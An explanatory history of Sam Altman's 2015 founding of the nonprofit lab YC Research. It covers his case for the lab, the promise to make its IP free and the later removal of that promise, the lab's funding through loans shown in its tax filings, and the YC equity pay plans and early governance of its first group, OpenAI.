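# The founding of YC Research in 2015: Sam Altman's nonprofit lab and its stated aims

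## What Altman announced and why he thought a new lab was needed

YC Research (YCR) was a nonprofit research lab that Sam Altman, then president of the American startup investor Y Combinator (YC), announced on 7 October 2015. Altman intended it for fundamental research, which seeks new knowledge without a product in view, and promised it $10 million of his own money. Its first group became OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company. The lab separated from YC in 2020 and is now called OpenResearch.

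Altman (2015) announced the lab in a short blog post, *YC Research*. He wrote that it would start with a single group and add others "if that goes well". He expected to introduce the first group in a month or two, and did not name its field or members in the post. In a question-and-answer session a few days later, he said only that the research areas were "interesting ones", according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman talks YC Research, stock options and coffee*. The only name to come out was Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. The group's field and its other members became public when OpenAI launched that December.

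YC later cut passages from the post. The full text survives in Y Combinator's *YC Research*, as captured by the Internet Archive on 15 February 2016. The case for a new lab is the same in both versions, except for a remark about researchers' pay.

### Y Combinator under Altman

YC, founded in 2005, buys small stakes in very young companies. In 2015 it admitted a batch of them twice a year and gave each one money, advice and introductions to other investors. Y Combinator's *The New Deal* set the terms at the time at $120,000 for 7% of a company, with no fees. YC's return therefore depended on what its shares were worth if a startup was later acquired or went public. Most startups never get that far, so a few large successes have to make up for the rest. Fortune's *Each new Y Combinator class worth more than a billion dollars* (2014) reported that Altman expected the companies in the next class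 to be worth about $10 million each and more than $1 billion together. A 7% share of $1 billion would be worth $70 million on paper.

Altman had been a founder in YC's first batch. Paul Graham, one of YC's founders, handed him the presidency in February 2014 because "YC needs to grow, and I'm not the best person to grow it," as Graham (2014) wrote in *Sam Altman for President*. YC then grew in several directions. By May 2014 it was taking biotechnology companies, according to BioCentury's *Y Combinator financial update* (2014). In July 2015 it opened a fellowship for teams at an earlier stage than its main programme accepted.

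A research lab was a larger departure than any of these. YC does not run the companies it funds. Years later, Altman said of that position in an interview, "At best you can govern" (Sataua, 2026, *Sam Altman says Y Combinator taught him how to govern OpenAI*). YC would employ YCR's researchers itself, and there would be no shares in their work to sell.

### Work that startups suit badly

Altman began his case for the lab by writing that startups, YC's main business, "aren't ideal" for work with a very long time horizon, very open-ended questions, or technology that no single company should own. The post gives no examples. These categories overlap, but each suits startups poorly for a different reason.

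The obstacle to long-term work at a startup is that the money runs out. YC hoped that its $120,000 would cover a startup's costs and its founders' living expenses for at least six months, after which the founders would normally need something to show the next investor. The jet engine is an example of work that cannot keep to such a schedule. Frank Whittle had the idea for his as a Royal Air Force cadet in 1928 and knew from early on what he wanted to build, but the first British jet aircraft did not fly until 1941.

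Open-ended questions are hard for a startup even when it has plenty of time, because it has no plan that an investor can value. Altman told The Information, a technology news site, that startups do best when the question is clear and the founders know "how to answer it". The article listed artificial intelligence, antivirals and basic research as fields that do not meet this condition. A group trying to build a thinking machine cannot say beforehand which method will work, and its members may not agree on what would count as success.

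The World Wide Web is an example of the remaining category, technology that no single company should own. Tim Berners-Lee had a working version at the physics laboratory CERN within two years of proposing it, so it didn't require a long time horizon or an answer to an open-ended question. But the Web became more useful as more people adopted it, and CERN helped it spread by giving up its rights to the software in 1993. A startup that did the same would have had much less to sell, and YC's 7% stake in it would have been worth little. This category is the reason the original post promised to make the lab's intellectual property free to all.

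### The argument for a new lab

From there the post goes on to an argument, though Altman scattered its parts over several paragraphs and a footnote. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Technological breakthroughs benefit everyone.
2. Investors pay for incremental progress, and the world has become very good at delivering it, but humanity also depends on unpredictable jumps.
3. Fundamental research, which produces the jumps, keeps losing funding.
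4. Existing research institutions reward the wrong things, such as "publishing lots of low-impact papers", and suffer from politics.
5. A small lab that welcomes outsiders with "slightly heretical ideas" can do better.

The first three premises, if true, show only that fundamental research deserves more money, which a donor could give to a university. The case for a new lab depends on the last two, which Altman argued for least.

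Altman also allowed for exceptions to the first premise. In the same post, he promised a process for dealing with "technology that could be dangerous", which would be unnecessary if every breakthrough helped everyone. The premise is easy to accept as a generalization about history, and little in the dispute over YCR depended on it.

### Pistons and jets

Altman illustrated the second premise with engines. He wrote that today's startups are very good at making "a super-efficient piston engine" but unlikely to fund the open-ended research that a jet engine requires. The history of the jet engine supports only part of this claim.

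Whittle struggled to find money, and the Air Ministry, which ran British military aviation, turned him down at first. In January 1936 he and two partners formed a private company, Power Jets. According to The National Archives, it was financed through an investment bank and had an authorised capital of £20,000. Authorised capital is the limit on the shares a company may issue, and Power Jets had far less cash in hand. *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a timeline of the company, puts spending by the end of 1936 at £2,000. In March 1937 the bankers, O. T. Falk and Partners, gave notice that they could not go beyond £5,000. That same month a government research committee called gas turbines a matter of urgency, but official support went to a rival project at the state's aircraft research establishment, and Power Jets got nothing. Whittle's engine first ran on 12 April.

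A founder with a patent and a few thousand pounds from outside shareholders built a working prototype while the state was still declining to pay, which is very close to how a startup works. The Air Ministry offered a contract worth about £6,000 only after the first run, and a year passed before all of the money was available, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history. A minister told Parliament in 1944 that the state had placed its research contract once it was apparent that Power Jets needed help, and he dated the work under it from March 1938 (Hansard, 1944). A contract for an aircraft followed in 1939, and the aircraft flew on 15 May 1941. The government nationalised the company in 1944.

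Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Frank Whittle* says that Germany flew a jet in 1939, before any of this was finished, and that Whittle blamed the British delay on ten years of indifference from the Air Ministry. Heinkel built the German aircraft as a private venture.

Private investors did pay for the jump from pistons to jets when it was cheapest and least certain, but Falk could not fund the work from prototype to aircraft. This supports a weaker claim than Altman's, that private capital may start such a project and then run short. Altman's claim was about what startups "today" will fund, and one case from the 1930s cannot settle that. Still, the example fits his argument awkwardly in other ways. By the late 1930s about six teams in three countries were working on jet engines, so the jump was hardly unpredictable. Whittle also knew both his question and his method, which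 by Altman's own test in The Information should have made the jet engine a good project for a startup, yet it belongs with the work that takes a long time and a lot of money.

### Was fundamental research losing its funding?

The third premise is the easiest to check, because the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) publishes yearly estimates of spending on basic research. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) defines basic research as work undertaken primarily to gain knowledge, "without any particular application or use in view". The dollar amounts below come from NCSES's *U.S. basic research expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. The shares of the economy are the same spending, before adjustment for inflation, divided by the gross domestic product (GDP) figures in NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2025).

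| US basic research, by who paid (billions of 2017 dollars) | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 43.6 | 44.8 | 38.3 |
| Business | 12.1 | 19.5 | 23.4 |
| Universities' own funds | 8.1 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Nonprofit organisations | 7.2 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| State and local government | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| **All sources** | **73.4** | **85.3** | **86.8** |
| All sources, share of GDP | 0.46% | 0.51% | 0.46% |
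| Federal government, share of GDP | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.20% |

Altman's claim was wrong about total funding but largely right about federal funding. After inflation, total spending on basic research rose by 18% in the decade to 2015, keeping pace with the economy, while federal spending on it fell by 12%. The federal decline from 2010 was nearly 15%, but temporary stimulus money had probably raised that year's figure. The federal share of the country's basic research funding fell from 59% in 2005 to 44% in 2015.

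Altman may well have had the government in mind. Fulcra's blog post *Sam Altman on the launch of Y Combinator’s new research lab* attributes to him the blunter claim that "the government cuts science funding every year". That is an exaggeration, since federal spending on basic research fell in six of the ten years and rose in the other four. But total federal funding for research and development had declined for four years in a row by 2015, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in 2016, and anyone following science policy that autumn would have heard about cuts.

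The growth in business spending is a problem for his argument. Companies nearly doubled their spending on basic research in the decade when, by his account, private money was going to incremental work. The business figures are less certain than the federal ones, because NCSES uses a model to estimate how non-federal money divides between basic research and other work, while for federal money it has survey answers. The business total also rises by about a third in 2013 alone. Even so, the upward trend is hard to dismiss. Altman's best reply is that businesses spent $20.2 billion of their $23.4 billion in business laboratories, and that corporate research is, in words Fulcra attributes to him, "not open enough", or too closely tied to what the company needs. His complaint would then be about a shortage of open research, which is easier to defend than the complaint in the post.

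The official definition of basic research excludes work with a use in view, so it would not cover Whittle's engine or, perhaps, much of what Altman planned. VentureBeat reported that YCR would probably concentrate on techniques that help to complete tasks, though Altman did not rule out questions that were merely interesting. The claim in his footnote that technological development is comparatively well funded has better support, since basic research made up only about 17% of all American research and development in 2015.

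YCR was too small to fill the gap, whatever the gap's true size. Its $10 million was about 1/8,400 of what the United States spent on basic research in 2015, so it could matter only if it worked differently from other labs.

### Broken institutions and small groups

Altman argued that existing institutions give out pay and power for the wrong achievements. He wrote that the "whole system" of rewarding minor papers and conference talks "seems broken". In the question-and-answer session, someone raised the possibility that a young researcher whose YCR project failed would be unable to get back into a university. Altman saw this as another reason to build alternatives to "a system that does not allow for failure".

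Many scientists shared the complaint. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, heard in the great majority of its conversations with scientists that breakthrough fundamental work was extremely difficult to do within the existing life sciences. Scientific American has described some possible causes. Federal agencies give small grants to individuals, who then spend their time raising money. Many salaries depend on those grants, which increases competition for jobs and publications, and Congress changes the budgets from year to year. A decade later, in *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), the White House still complained that too much of the research enterprise "has come to serve itself" and wanted agencies to support new kinds of research organisation.

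This testimony shows that the dissatisfaction was real and lasting, but it does not point to one remedy. The White House wants to invest directly in individual scientists, while the account in Scientific American treats small grants to individuals as one of the causes of the trouble. The steady salaries YCR intended to pay would address that problem fairly well. Altman's separate case for small groups rested on his belief that they "can do far more than most people think" and his observation that they usually have less politics.

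The belief presumably came from YC's experience, since the post describes the lab as welcoming heretical outsiders "just like we do for the startups we fund". But YC could take risks on such people because it backed hundreds of companies a year and needed only a few to succeed. YCR was to begin with one group, so it could not spread its risk this way. If that group failed, nobody could tell whether the idea of the lab was at fault or only the choice of project.

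### The 25-year horizon

Near the end of the post, Altman wrote that YC planned to do this "for a long time", and that if some projects took 25 years, "that's perfectly fine with us". This was striking from a firm whose standard investment was supposed to last a founder about six months. He was also directly addressing the first of the three obstacles, by telling prospective researchers that slowness alone would not count against them.

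YC said it would tolerate a 25-year horizon, but it did not set a minimum term, provide an endowment or promise that it would still be the lab's home in 2040. Spread over 25 years, Altman's gift would come to $400,000 a year, enough for a handful of salaries at most, so work on that timescale depended on money that nobody had yet pledged in the post. Growth beyond the first group was also conditional.

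YC's part in the lab lasted less than five years. According to a note dated 5 June 2020, now at the top of the shortened post, the lab and its projects have no further affiliation with YC and had already run independently for several years. Altman was no longer YC's president by that date. The post still includes the sentence about 25 years, which the separation did not contradict, since a project could continue that long outside YC. The reason given in the note is harder to reconcile with Altman's original argument. YC had found that it helped founders and researchers most through its batch programme, but Altman had started the lab because of that format's limits.

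## What the promise of openness covered, and how its wording changed

Altman made this promise about technology that no single company should own: "Any IP developed will be made available freely to everyone." IP, or intellectual property, means legal rights over inventions, software and writing, such as patents and copyright. Y Combinator later cut this sentence along with other passages, and its exact wording comes from the Internet Archive's copy of February 2016.

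Press reports from October 2015 confirm the substance of the promise. The Verge's *Y Combinator is launching its own in-house moonshot group* (2015) reported that YCR would give away its intellectual property, and TNW's *Y Combinator is launching a research lab for moonshot projects* (2015) reported that its technologies would be free to everyone. Ronson's *Y Combinator Announces Ambitious Science Research Funding* gave the closest paraphrase, keeping nearly all of Altman's words.

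### What Altman promised to give away

The promise gave "everyone" the right to use YCR's inventions without paying for a licence, including large companies and competitors of YC's own startups. Altman did not explain how this would work. YCR could have given up its rights, as CERN did with the Web, or kept its patents and licensed them to anyone at no charge. A patent owner can attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring users to share their improvements, so it matters whether "freely" meant only free of charge or also free of conditions.

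Altman expected the promise to help his researchers collaborate with people elsewhere. He said so in the post and again a few days later, when, VentureBeat reported, he said the IP policy would make such work "super super easy". Collaborating institutions normally have to agree on who will own the results, and YCR would have had little to bargain for. But the promise could not bind the other institution, so a university that claims its professors' inventions would still have had a claim on its share of a joint one.

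Altman's sentence about IP did not oblige anyone to publish. In general, nobody owns the result of a failed experiment or a new measurement, so a lab could give away all its patents and still keep such findings private. Some definitions of IP also include trade secrets, which have value only while they stay secret. If Altman meant those too, YCR would have had to disclose them eventually, but he set no date.

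Altman did not promise that the lab would share its work quickly either. The startup Think Lab responded to the announcement with *A suggestion for YC Research*, which went beyond his promise by urging scientists to share their work "early and often" so that outsiders could comment while it was still in progress. Think Lab had an interest in the matter, since it had built a platform for exactly this and offered it to Altman.

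Altman also did not say that YCR would release all its code as open source. Open-source software comes with its source code and permission to change and share it. A lab could let everyone run a program for free and still keep the source code private. VentureBeat wrote of YCR "open-sourcing the solution" to long-term problems, but the phrase was the reporter's. Altman did use the term in the question-and-answer session that followed, but about a stock-option plan that YC meant to draft for startup employees.

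OpenAI, which launched that December, vowed to make its results public and its patents royalty-free, according to the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open AI*. Altman's announcement of YCR included an equivalent promise about patents but none about results.

### Release and danger

Altman added two qualifications in brackets directly after the promise. Researchers would have "full discretion over when they're ready to release their work", and YC would "have a process in place to address technology that could be dangerous".

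Researchers had discretion over "when" to release their work, which implies that they would release it at some point, so someone who never meant to would have been stretching the terms. The process for dangerous technology is much vaguer. Altman did not define danger or say who would judge it, and "address" could mean anything from a short delay to permanent secrecy. He also did not say what would happen if the process conflicted with the researchers' discretion. Researchers could already hold back whatever worried them, so the process would have been needed mainly when a researcher wanted to release something and somebody else objected. In those cases, the researcher's discretion could not have been full.

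The Information listed antivirals among the open-ended fields, so a YCR group could plausibly have found a molecule that stops a virus from multiplying. Under this wording, if YCR patented the molecule, it could not sell one drug company an exclusive licence or reserve the rights for a startup that YC had funded. But Altman did not say whether YCR would take out patents at all. If it published the structure without one, nobody else could later patent the same molecule.

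Either way, someone would have to pay for clinical trials, and drug companies usually rely on exclusive rights to earn that money back. American law gives a company that wins approval for a new active ingredient five years of protection even without a patent, but that may not be long enough to recover the money. The company could also patent its own improvements, such as a better way of making the drug, and Altman's promise would not have prevented that.

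A researcher who withheld finished work for six years would have broken no rule in the announcement. It is less clear who would have decided whether to release a joint result if the researchers disagreed, or work left behind by someone who had moved to another lab. Altman said in the question-and-answer session that the head of each group would give the team a lot of autonomy, which suggests that YCR would have been reluctant to force a release. But a long delay could have defeated the purpose of the promise. Since 2013, an American patent has gone to the first inventor to file, so if another lab had made the same invention and filed while the YCR researcher waited, YCR could have lost the chance to give it away.

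The hardest case is harmful software, such as a program that finds security holes in computer systems and breaks in through them. It would be useful both to the people who defend those systems and to criminals. Altman's process would have applied to it, so the promise of free IP did not commit YCR to putting the program online. Very little else is settled. "Could be dangerous" describes a great deal of ordinary technology. YCR might have wanted to give the program only to defenders, but that is hard to reconcile with "everyone".

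### Plans for the AI group

Altman was more specific in private emails with Elon Musk, but only about the group that became OpenAI, not the rest of YCR. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, planned the group with Altman and later sued him and OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission. The emails became public through that case, Musk v. Altman.

In May 2015, Altman asked Musk whether YC should start an AI project whose technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". He sent a fuller plan on 24 June. According to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that required, five people would decide, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He also expected a continuing discussion about which work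 to open-source and which to withhold. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

This plan is compatible with what Altman announced for YCR in October, since a foundation can own a technology and still license it to everyone for free, but the emphasis is different. In June he wanted a small board to decide how the technology would be used in unclear cases, while in the public post he offered the lab's IP to everybody and let the researchers decide when to release it.

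In October 2015, the month of the announcement, Altman suggested to Musk that the AI group have a Safety Board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. The two of them would be its first members, and up to three others might join over the following year. Presumably the researchers would hold the first key and could not release something dangerous unless the board agreed. This is probably the closest thing on record to the "process" in the public post, though it was worked out for only one group. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

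By 20 November the plan had become more formal, according to another email that OpenAI has published. Altman, Musk and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on the board of "YC AI", the group's working name, and would add two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

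A contract would have bound researchers far more tightly than a line in a blog post, but the rule would have applied to much less. Software for emptying bank accounts is dangerous, but it hardly threatens humanity, so under this wording the researchers might have been able to release it without asking the board. The board was also less separate from the researchers than the phrase "second key" suggests, since Sutskever was to direct the research. In his reply, Musk objected to the group's closeness to YC and to the plan for pay, but not to the consent rule.

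YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, a draft launch announcement for its AI group from that month, does describe the terms for all of YCR. It says the group would share its work freely with the world "as with the rest of YCR", at the researchers' discretion and with an exception for safety. "Work" is broader than IP, but the researchers had discretion over whether to share as well as when, so they could apparently have withheld something permanently. The draft also makes safety an explicit exception, whereas Altman had promised only to "address" danger. The group launched under another name and with another announcement, so the draft is evidence of how its writers understood YCR's terms, but it did not change them.

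When OpenAI launched on 11 December, Y Combinator's *OpenAI* (2015) described it as the first group "affiliated with" YC Research. Within a month, OpenAI's founders were discussing how long to remain open. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup." YCR's promise of free IP was still online six weeks later. Altman's wording for YCR would have allowed much of what Sutskever proposed, because Altman had never promised that the lab would share its science by any particular date.

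### The passages YC removed

The version of the post that Y Combinator marked "Updated on 2/13/17" lacks five passages from the original, including the promise about IP. The Internet Archive's copy of the original dates from four months after the announcement, but reports from the time rule out that YC added any of the five in those months. Crowdfund Insider's *Y Combinator Ignites More Innovation through New Non-Profit, YC Research Funding* reproduced two of the passages word for word, and a reader copied part of the footnote on pay on the day the post appeared.

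| Passage missing from the shortened post | Who reported it in October 2015 |
|---|---|
| YCR will make its IP free to everyone | The Verge, VentureBeat, Ronson, TNW |
| Researchers will receive YC equity as well as a salary | VentureBeat, Crowdfund Insider, TNW |
| Researchers will be full-time YC employees | VentureBeat, Crowdfund Insider, TNW |
| Researchers will have full access to YC and its network | Crowdfund Insider |
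| A footnote explains why YCR wants to match the pay at companies | A reader, on 7 October |

The rest of the text is the same, apart from small formatting changes. Y Combinator's current page has the same shortened text under the 2020 note about the separation.

Given the label, 13 February 2017 is the most likely date for the cuts, though YC could have made some of them earlier without marking the page. The IP sentence was certainly gone by September 2017, because it is missing from YC Research's *About YCR*, an entry an outside cataloguer compiled from the post that month.

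Neither YC nor Altman appears to have explained the edit in public. A week after the date on the label, Altman (2017), in *2017 YC Annual Letter*, described YCR and its five groups without mentioning IP or the changes to the post. He wrote that YCR sometimes funded external organisations, which no longer matched his deleted statement that YC would employ the researchers "instead of us making grants to other organizations". He did not connect the two, and the letter contains no similar hint about the IP promise. The 2020 note covers only the separation.

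After the cut, the post still has the sentence that begins "Because of the openness", but not the promise it referred to. That sentence now follows the bracketed remark about researchers' discretion and dangerous technology, which set limits on the missing promise. Altman's opening remark about technology that no one company should own also remains, but nothing in the post explains who would own what YCR developed.

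Removing a sentence from a blog post does not show that YCR stopped giving its IP away. In *HARC*, Altman (2016) had announced a later YCR group, the Human Advancement Research Community, whose mission included "freely sharing ideas and technology". The announcement is still on YC's site with that phrase intact. The phrase goes further than the original promise in one respect, because it covers ideas, which nobody can patent or copyright as such. But it describes one group's mission, and Altman did not repeat his commitment for the whole lab in that announcement.

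## How the lab was to be funded, staffed and governed

Altman's announcement said he would "personally donate $10 million" to start the lab, the only funding figure it gave, and that YC would soon raise more for specific groups. Lessin wrote in *Y Combinator Launches Research Non-Profit* that Altman was "financing" the lab with $10 million of his own money. "Financing" fits the later tax filings better than "donate", because they show Altman lending the lab millions of dollars in its early years.

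A few days later, Altman wrote on Hacker News, YC's forum, that he expected YCR to commit more than $100 million to some projects over time, VentureBeat reported. He also wrote that "very rich people and large organizations" had offered money since the announcement, but did not name them or say how much.

### What $10 million would buy

In a February 2016 email to Musk, Greg Brockman put the salary of the founding team at OpenAI, the lab's first group, at $275,000. At that rate, $10 million would pay ten researchers for about 3.6 years, or fewer than two researchers for the 25 years that Altman was willing to wait for results.

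A lab has to pay for offices, payroll taxes and benefits as well as salaries. Salaries made up about 61% of YCR's spending in 2016, according to its tax filing as republished by Siviq, a website that analyses nonprofits. At that ratio, ten researchers would use up Altman's $10 million gift in a little over two years, and the lab would then need other donors to continue.

### What arrived, and from whom

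American charities report their finances each year on Form 990, which is public except for most donors' names. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Open Research Lab Inc*, which collects the lab's filings under its current legal name.

| Year | Gifts received ($ millions) | Spending ($ millions) | Debts at year end ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
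| 2018 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| 2019 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 10.2 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 15.1 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 14.6 |
| 2022 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 14.7 |
| 2023 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| 2024 | 18.2 | 3.8 | 0.03 |

Altman lent YCR $5.2 million in 2016 to cover its operations, under a written agreement that the board approved. The lab also received $1 million in gifts that year from a source not named in the public version of the filing. According to its filing on Siviq, the lab owed Altman $9.58 million by the end of 2019, close to the sum he had promised to donate.

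Altman may also have made gifts, but the same filing shows that he gave the lab no more than about $1.7 million directly from 2016 to 2019. A charity must report the sum of the amounts by which each private donor's gifts exceed 2% of its total support. For those years, YCR reported about $1.5 million on total support of $10.4 million. If Altman accounted for all of that excess, he gave $1.5 million plus the 2%, which was about $0.2 million. The rule exempts gifts from other public charities, so he could have given more through one.

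Cause IQ's *Open Research Lab* lists two institutional donors. YC Org, a charity linked to YC, gave $5,527,500, and Viewpoints Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Alan Kay, gave $401,713. Cause IQ does not date the gifts, but their total is within $20,000 of everything YCR received in 2017, so both were probably made that year. If so, YC Org supplied more than half of the $10.3 million in gifts the lab received in its first four years of filings.

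The debt disappeared in 2024, when the lab's liabilities fell by $15 million and its gifts rose to $18.2 million, while its assets changed little. Altman may have forgiven the loan, which the lab would then have recorded as a gift, or other donors may have supplied the money to repay him. The summary figures fit either explanation. If he forgave the loan, he gave more than he had promised, but about nine years after the announcement.

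Press accounts of Altman's donations may count the loan. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent, and helping* reported that he had "contributed" $14 million to the lab's later study of cash payments. The lab owed its officers and directors a similar amount, $14.9 million, at the end of 2023, according to Siviq's *Open Research Lab Inc*. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported in July that the lab had received more than $20 million from Altman and OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The lab's gifts up to the end of 2023 totaled $25.5 million, of which YC Org and Viewpoints had supplied $5.9 million. That leaves $19.6 million from all other donors, so the newspaper's figure must include either loans or 2024 gifts.

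The loan still let the researchers do their work, and it was cheap, with interest of about 1% in 2023, which the lab added to the debt instead of paying. But Altman could ask for the money back, and the lab owed more than it owned at the end of every year from 2016 to 2023. It therefore depended on him both to provide money and not to demand repayment.

The lab never approached the scale Altman had described on Hacker News. It spent $41.7 million in total from 2016 to 2024, less than half of what he had expected some individual projects to receive.

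### Who would control it

Altman's announcement does not mention a board. The 2016 filing lists four voting board members: Altman, Patrick Scaglia, Jonathan Levy (secretary and treasurer) and Chris Clark (president and chief operating officer). It lists none as independent, which under the form's definition excludes people with certain financial ties to the charity.

By 2019 the lab counted three of its four directors as independent. Clark was on its payroll, so the three presumably included Altman, which is hard to reconcile with the $9.58 million the lab owed him. He was its main creditor, so a board that wanted to overrule him would have had to consider what he might do about the debt.

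### The staffing plan

Altman wanted YC to employ the researchers full-time instead of giving out grants. A scientist on a grant usually has to keep a post elsewhere and reapply when the money runs out, while an employee can concentrate on the research. Employment also brought the researchers closer to YC, whose startups would be a steady source of problems to work on. But if YC lost interest, a researcher could lose a job and not just a grant.

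The 2016 filing is ambiguous about who employed the researchers. It attributes their pay to YCR, including $2.8 million in ordinary wages, but reports that the lab had no employees. YC may have been the formal employer, as Altman had planned, or an outside payroll company may have handled the paperwork. By 2019 YCR reported 16 employees of its own.

Each group was to have a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of its research. Altman said on Hacker News that this person could reconsider a direction that proved "really unfruitful". Principal investigators at universities also usually decide when to drop an idea, so YC Research would differ in who judged the investigator. Altman wanted to judge researchers by the quality of their output instead of counting papers, but he did not say who would do the judging or when YC would close a group.

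Altman planned to recruit by asking very smart people for the three smartest people they knew in a field, then pursuing the names that kept coming up. This is a sensible way to find excellent researchers quickly, but it fits poorly with his welcome to outsiders with "slightly heretical ideas". Anyone several experts name independently is already well known to them, and people with heretical ideas may be known mainly for being wrong. An application process, which would have suited outsiders better, was to come later.

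The lab's 2016 staff fit its recruitment method. Dan Ingalls, co-creator of the influential programming language Smalltalk, earned $267,179, and the interface designer Bret Victor earned $200,385. Both had long-established reputations, though Victor was also fairly unorthodox in wanting to replace the computer screen with whole rooms.

### Salary plus YC equity

Altman also promised researchers shares in YC, in a passage that YC later cut. A nonprofit has no shares of its own to offer, and he thought researchers should earn about as much as they could at a large company or a startup. He wrote in a footnote that many of the best researchers had to choose between "high-paying engineering work to support their families" and the research they wanted to do.

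He called this equity "fairly low-risk" because YC funded hundreds of companies a year. Spreading the stake that widely protected its owner against the failure of any one startup, but YC's returns came mainly from a few large successes, so the stake's value still depended on YC finding them. In his email, Brockman also assumed that OpenAI's staff would wait eight years before they could sell YC stock. He reduced its expected value by 20% for each year, so stock that might fetch $750,000 at the end counted as $125,000 in a job offer.

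In June 2015, when Altman and Musk were planning the AI group, Altman had given Musk another reason for using YC equity. The researchers could earn a great deal without their gains depending on their own inventions, which he expected to remove some of the conflict. Staff who own shares in their lab gain when it keeps a valuable invention to itself, whereas researchers with YC shares could give the invention away and still become rich if startups did well.

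This works as long as the invention does not affect YC's startups. Suppose a YCR researcher owns 0.25% of YC, the stake that Brockman listed for OpenAI's founding team, and YC owns 7% of a startup worth $1 billion. The researcher's indirect share of the startup is worth about $175,000 on paper, ignoring any dilution and other claims on YC's profits. If the researcher releases free software that does what the startup sells, much of that value could be lost. The researcher therefore has a reason not to release it, though a weaker one than the startup's founder would have. The stake could also draw researchers towards problems whose solution would help YC's companies.

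Altman wrote in the announcement that YC was not starting the lab to help its startups succeed or to add to "our bottom line". The equity would have given every researcher a personal interest in that bottom line. It would also have complicated the lab's position as a charity, because a charity must keep staff pay reasonable and a stake in a private investment firm is hard to value.

It is unclear whether any of YCR's own researchers received YC shares. Charities report on Form 990 whether their leaders or best-paid staff took part in an equity-based pay arrangement with the charity or a related organisation. YCR answered no for 2016 and 2019. Those answers are evidence that the people listed did not receive the promised shares, but YC could have given them shares under an arrangement that the lab did not think it had to report.

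### OpenAI as the first group

Altman had been working on the AI group for months before he announced YCR. On 25 May 2015 he asked Musk about starting "a Manhattan Project for AI" at YC. He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk thought it was "probably worth a conversation".

By 24 June the plan had changed, and Altman proposed starting with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, California, who would receive a competitive salary and YC equity. He no longer wanted the staff's reward to depend on the project's success, as it had in the May plan. Musk agreed to everything. The announcement of YCR that October also offered a salary and YC equity, so Altman had probably extended the AI group's terms to the whole lab.

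By November Altman planned to set up YC AI as a Delaware nonprofit. He had written in June that whoever ran the team probably should not sit on its board, but he now wanted Sutskever, the research director, to have a seat. In a reply of 20 November, which OpenAI has published, Musk objected that the group should be "independent from (but supported by) YC" and not sound like a subsidiary. He also wrote that YC stock on top of a salary from the nonprofit "muddies the alignment of incentives".

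Musk suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corporation is an ordinary American company, with shareholders and taxable profits. He did not explain how the pay would work, but such a company could have given its employees shares. They would then have gained directly from the success of their own research, which Altman had wanted to avoid since June. Each man could say that his scheme aligned incentives, but they had different concerns. Altman worried that researchers would profit from what they withheld, while Musk worried about people working for one organisation and owning part of another.

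Musk relaxed this objection two days later, when he approved Brockman's job-offer template on condition that the default became a cash bonus earned over time, which staff could convert into stock in YC or possibly SpaceX, his rocket company. SpaceX stock would have muddied the incentives in the same way. By February 2016 the founding team's package was a $275,000 salary plus 0.25% of YC's stock, worth about $260,000 at the time of the offer by Brockman's method.

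OpenAI found it hard to match what companies paid. Brockman's template had offered $175,000. On launch day Altman told Musk that the rival AI lab DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. Even then, Brockman knew of one candidate making $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, and of a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. Altman wanted researchers to earn as much as they would in industry, but for the most sought-after people in AI that was already impossible unless YC's stock did extremely well.

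OpenAI launched on 11 December as a group "affiliated with" YCR, the looser tie that Musk had wanted. Musk had also objected in November that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside the spending of Google and Facebook, and had offered to cover whatever others did not provide of a $1 billion commitment. OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure and listed YCR among its donors. YCR's filing for 2016 shows no grants to any organisation, so any support it gave OpenAI that year took another form. YC Org reportedly passed on $10 million from the Musk Foundation to OpenAI in 2016, while OpenAI waited for its charitable status.

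OpenAI was a weak test of the staffing plan that Altman had published in October. It was a nonprofit and offered its researchers YC stock, but it had its own board, made its own job offers and relied on far larger donors than YC Research ever had.

### Later groups and the separation from YC

YCR added two groups in 2016. One, the Human Advancement Research Community (HARC), explored programming languages, virtual reality and new ways of using computers. Kay inspired it, and Ingalls and Victor worked there. The other group studied basic income, a regular payment with no conditions attached. Altman had offered to fund an experiment because he expected technology to destroy jobs while creating great wealth, according to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). He wanted to know whether people with a secure income would "sit around and play video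 games" or create new things.

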